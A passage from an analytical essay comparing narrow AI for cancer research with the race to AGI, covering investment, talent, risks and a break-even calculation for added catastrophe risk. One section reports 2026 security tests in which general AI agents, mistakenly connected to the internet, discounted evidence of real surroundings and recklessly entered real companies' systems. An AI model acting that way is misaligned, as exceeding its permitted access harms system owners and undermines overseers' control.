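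The comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets worldwide private investment against one public agency. Drug companies spend well over $200 billion a year on research, and Transformer reports that more than $70 billion went into applying AI to the life sciences between 2020 and 2024. Much of the $540 billion pays for data centres, which also run the models that biologists use.

It is hard to know what investors would do if AGI projects stopped. Aguirre expects AI companies to make smaller systems better and more specialised, but those systems could be built for advertising or office software. Shareholders might prefer their money back. Congress sets the National Cancer Institute's budget, so the institute would not automatically receive any of the money.

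Even so, a small share would make a large difference. Moving 1% of the $540 billion to cancer research would provide $5.4 billion, or three-quarters of the institute's budget. The premise holds even if most of the money doesn't move, but someone would have to direct the share that does. Investors did not fund trials of halicin because they did not expect to earn the money back. They would have the same reason to avoid an unprofitable antibiotic after AGI projects stopped. Governments and charities could pay for work that investors won't fund, but they could also do that now.

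The evidence that AGI takes scarce talent from biomedical research is mixed. Pierson met Amodei 15 years ago, when Amodei worked in a laboratory that developed early tests for cancer. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, so cancer research lost at least one gifted scientist to AI. But Javorsky says there are already more biomedical scientists than laboratories can support. If so, moving AI researchers into biology would do less good than paying for laboratory equipment and experiments.

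Computing power is an even weaker example. Javorsky describes today's useful AI as nearly free compared with superintelligence, and AlphaFold 2 took little computing power to train. AGI companies' use of computing power doesn't hold back systems that need so little of it. These systems usually lack data, which is expensive to collect. Javorsky points to UK Biobank as a model, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years with scans and detailed measurements.

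General models also help applied work. They help Pierson's students, and Anthropic told investors that its models could cut the time needed to write clinical trial reports from months to minutes. Writing reports is a small part of a trial, but the time saved would still be useful. Spending on general AI therefore takes some money away from applied work but also partly serves as an investment in it, and nobody has measured the net effect.

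### How the risks differ

Several general-purpose AI agents entered real computer systems during security tests in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases involving its Claude models. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide their actions. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

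AlphaFold could not have done this, even with an internet connection, because it can only predict the shapes of molecules. The incidents are good evidence that general agents pose risks that most narrow systems don't. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, since people had connected the models to the internet by mistake and the models were doing tasks testers had given them.

The incidents depended on autonomy as well as breadth. A general model that only answered questions could explain how a computer system works but could not enter one. Someone worried by these cases could restrict what general models may do unsupervised without making them narrower. Aguirre proposes something close to this.

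Breadth creates a different problem, which affected medical researchers in June 2026. Pierson writes that Anthropic feared people might use its new model, Fable 5, to develop biological weapons, so it initially blocked most basic biology questions. That made the model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. A few days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, probably because of concerns about hacking, and Anthropic shut it down for a time. A laboratory that relied on Fable 5 to study tumours therefore lost access because of concerns unrelated to its research, a risk that breast-screening software does not carry.

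Amodei gives the premise some support. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the level of AI that raises concerns for civilisation is the powerful AI he described in his earlier essay, the same AI he thinks could compress a century of biology into a decade.

Narrow systems can do great harm too. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that a drug-design program had proposed thousands of molecules in less than six hours that it predicted would be highly poisonous, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of them. Predicting toxicity, one of Javorsky's main examples of useful narrow AI, relies on the same knowledge.

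People can reply that a drug-design program is dangerous only in the hands of someone who wants to cause harm and has the means to make the molecule. Governments have experience controlling laboratories and chemicals. This makes the program different from an agent that acts on its own, but the difference is not very reassuring if anyone can download the program. Aguirre accepts this and wants strict limits on what developers release to the public. He also expects the tools he would permit to bring more fraud, manipulation and unemployment.

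Postponing AGI could also increase other dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but it also postpones a safe superintelligence that might protect people from engineered diseases and other threats. Whether delay lowers the total risk depends on how large the danger from AI is compared with these other threats. The premise that narrow systems mostly lack the risk of escaping control is right, but a world without AGI still has catastrophic risks.

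### The cost of waiting

Cancer kills more than 188,000 people a week, according to Transformer, or almost 10 million a year. If AGI would bring a complete cure, postponing it by one year would cause roughly that many deaths. The true number depends on how much sooner AGI would bring cures than narrow systems and existing general models would, and it could be very small if clinical trials are the main source of delay.

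Pierson has more reason than most people to want a cure quickly. She carries a mutation that gives her a one in four chance of breast cancer by age 40, and surgeons have already removed her ovaries. In a passage that Transformer quotes, she writes, "I will wait a little longer for a cure", even if it means losing her fertility and living with the risk, so that people can approach powerful AI more carefully. She also doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, so she expects to lose less by waiting than Amodei would expect her to.

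Her statement counters the suggestion that only people with nothing to lose from a delay would ask for one. But someone with advanced cancer who might have a year to live could reasonably choose differently, and neither patient can decide for the other.

Aguirre writes that if people wait until AGI is safe, almost everyone will still receive its benefits. "Almost everyone" is fair for a short delay, but less so for a longer one. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, so a five-year wait would exclude about 4% of the people now alive, and a ten-year wait about 7.5%, or 600 million people.

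### A break-even condition

A simple calculation can compare these costs. Let *T* be the number of years by which rushing to AGI would bring cures forward, compared with putting narrow systems first. Let *L* be the years of life that those cures would save in each year, *p* the probability of catastrophe that rushing adds, and *V* the years of life that a catastrophe would destroy. Rushing saves more life than it costs, on average, if:

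*T* × *L* > *p* × *V*

The break-even value of *p* is therefore *T* × *L* / *V*. Suppose rushing brings cures forward by ten years, and the cures prevent 10 million deaths a year, saving 15 years of life each. Then *T* × *L* is 10 × 150 million, or 1.5 billion years. If a catastrophe killed 8 billion people with an average of 40 years left, *V* would be 320 billion. The break-even probability is 1.5/320, or about 0.47%. The table changes one assumption at a time, and all its figures are illustrative.

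| Assumption | Years of life gained by rushing | Years of life lost in a catastrophe | Break-even added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.5 billion | 320 billion | 0.47% |
| Cures come 3 years sooner, not 10 | 0.45 billion | 320 billion | 0.14% |
| Cures prevent 30 million deaths a year | 4.5 billion | 320 billion | 1.4% |
| 100 billion future people also count, with 75 years each | 1.5 billion | 7,820 billion | 0.02% |
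| AGI would also give everyone about 1,000 more years | 600 billion | 8,000 billion | 7.5% |

In the last row, each of the 600 million people who would die during a ten-year wait would lose 1,000 years of life, and so would each of the 8 billion people affected by a catastrophe. Because the loss per person is the same, the break-even risk equals the share of people who would die while waiting.

Varying the speed or number of cures changes the answer by a factor of about three. The last two assumptions change it much more, and the answers they produce differ by a factor of nearly 400. The result therefore depends mainly on whose lives count and whether AGI would greatly extend them, and medical evidence cannot settle either question.

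*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) sets the stricter standard, arguing that because extinction is permanent, people should reduce the risk to a negligible level, such as 0.001% per century, before accepting it for the sake of AI's benefits. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes the usual reason for counting future generations so heavily. It argues that if AI systems replaced people, intelligent life could still spread through the universe, so the loss would fall on the eight billion people now alive. That would justify the smaller figures for *V* only to readers who value a future of AI systems about as much as one of human descendants.

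The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case for moving quickly. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without a major medical advance. He finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting if we count only people who already exist. His simplest model compares superintelligence now with no superintelligence at all. If people have 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it, a 3% chance of success gives them an expected 42 years, so building it is the better choice in this model even with a 97% chance that everyone dies.

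That comparison does not apply to someone who wants AGI later, when it is safer. For them, the relevant figure is closer to the 7.5% in the table. The model also implies that it would be right to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, a conclusion almost nobody would accept. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that it leaves out the effects on future generations, and that anyone deciding what is best overall would have to consider them. Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

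*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much extinction risk a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept in return for the wealth that transformative AI could bring. If extinction could happen only once, at the moment AI took control, the planner would accept a risk of less than 0.28%, which is close to the table's starting case.

The break-even figure applies to the risk that rushing adds, which may be much smaller than the total risk from AGI. In the starting case, a ten-year wait has to remove about 47% of the total risk to be worthwhile if that risk is 1%, but only about 5% of it if the risk is 10%.
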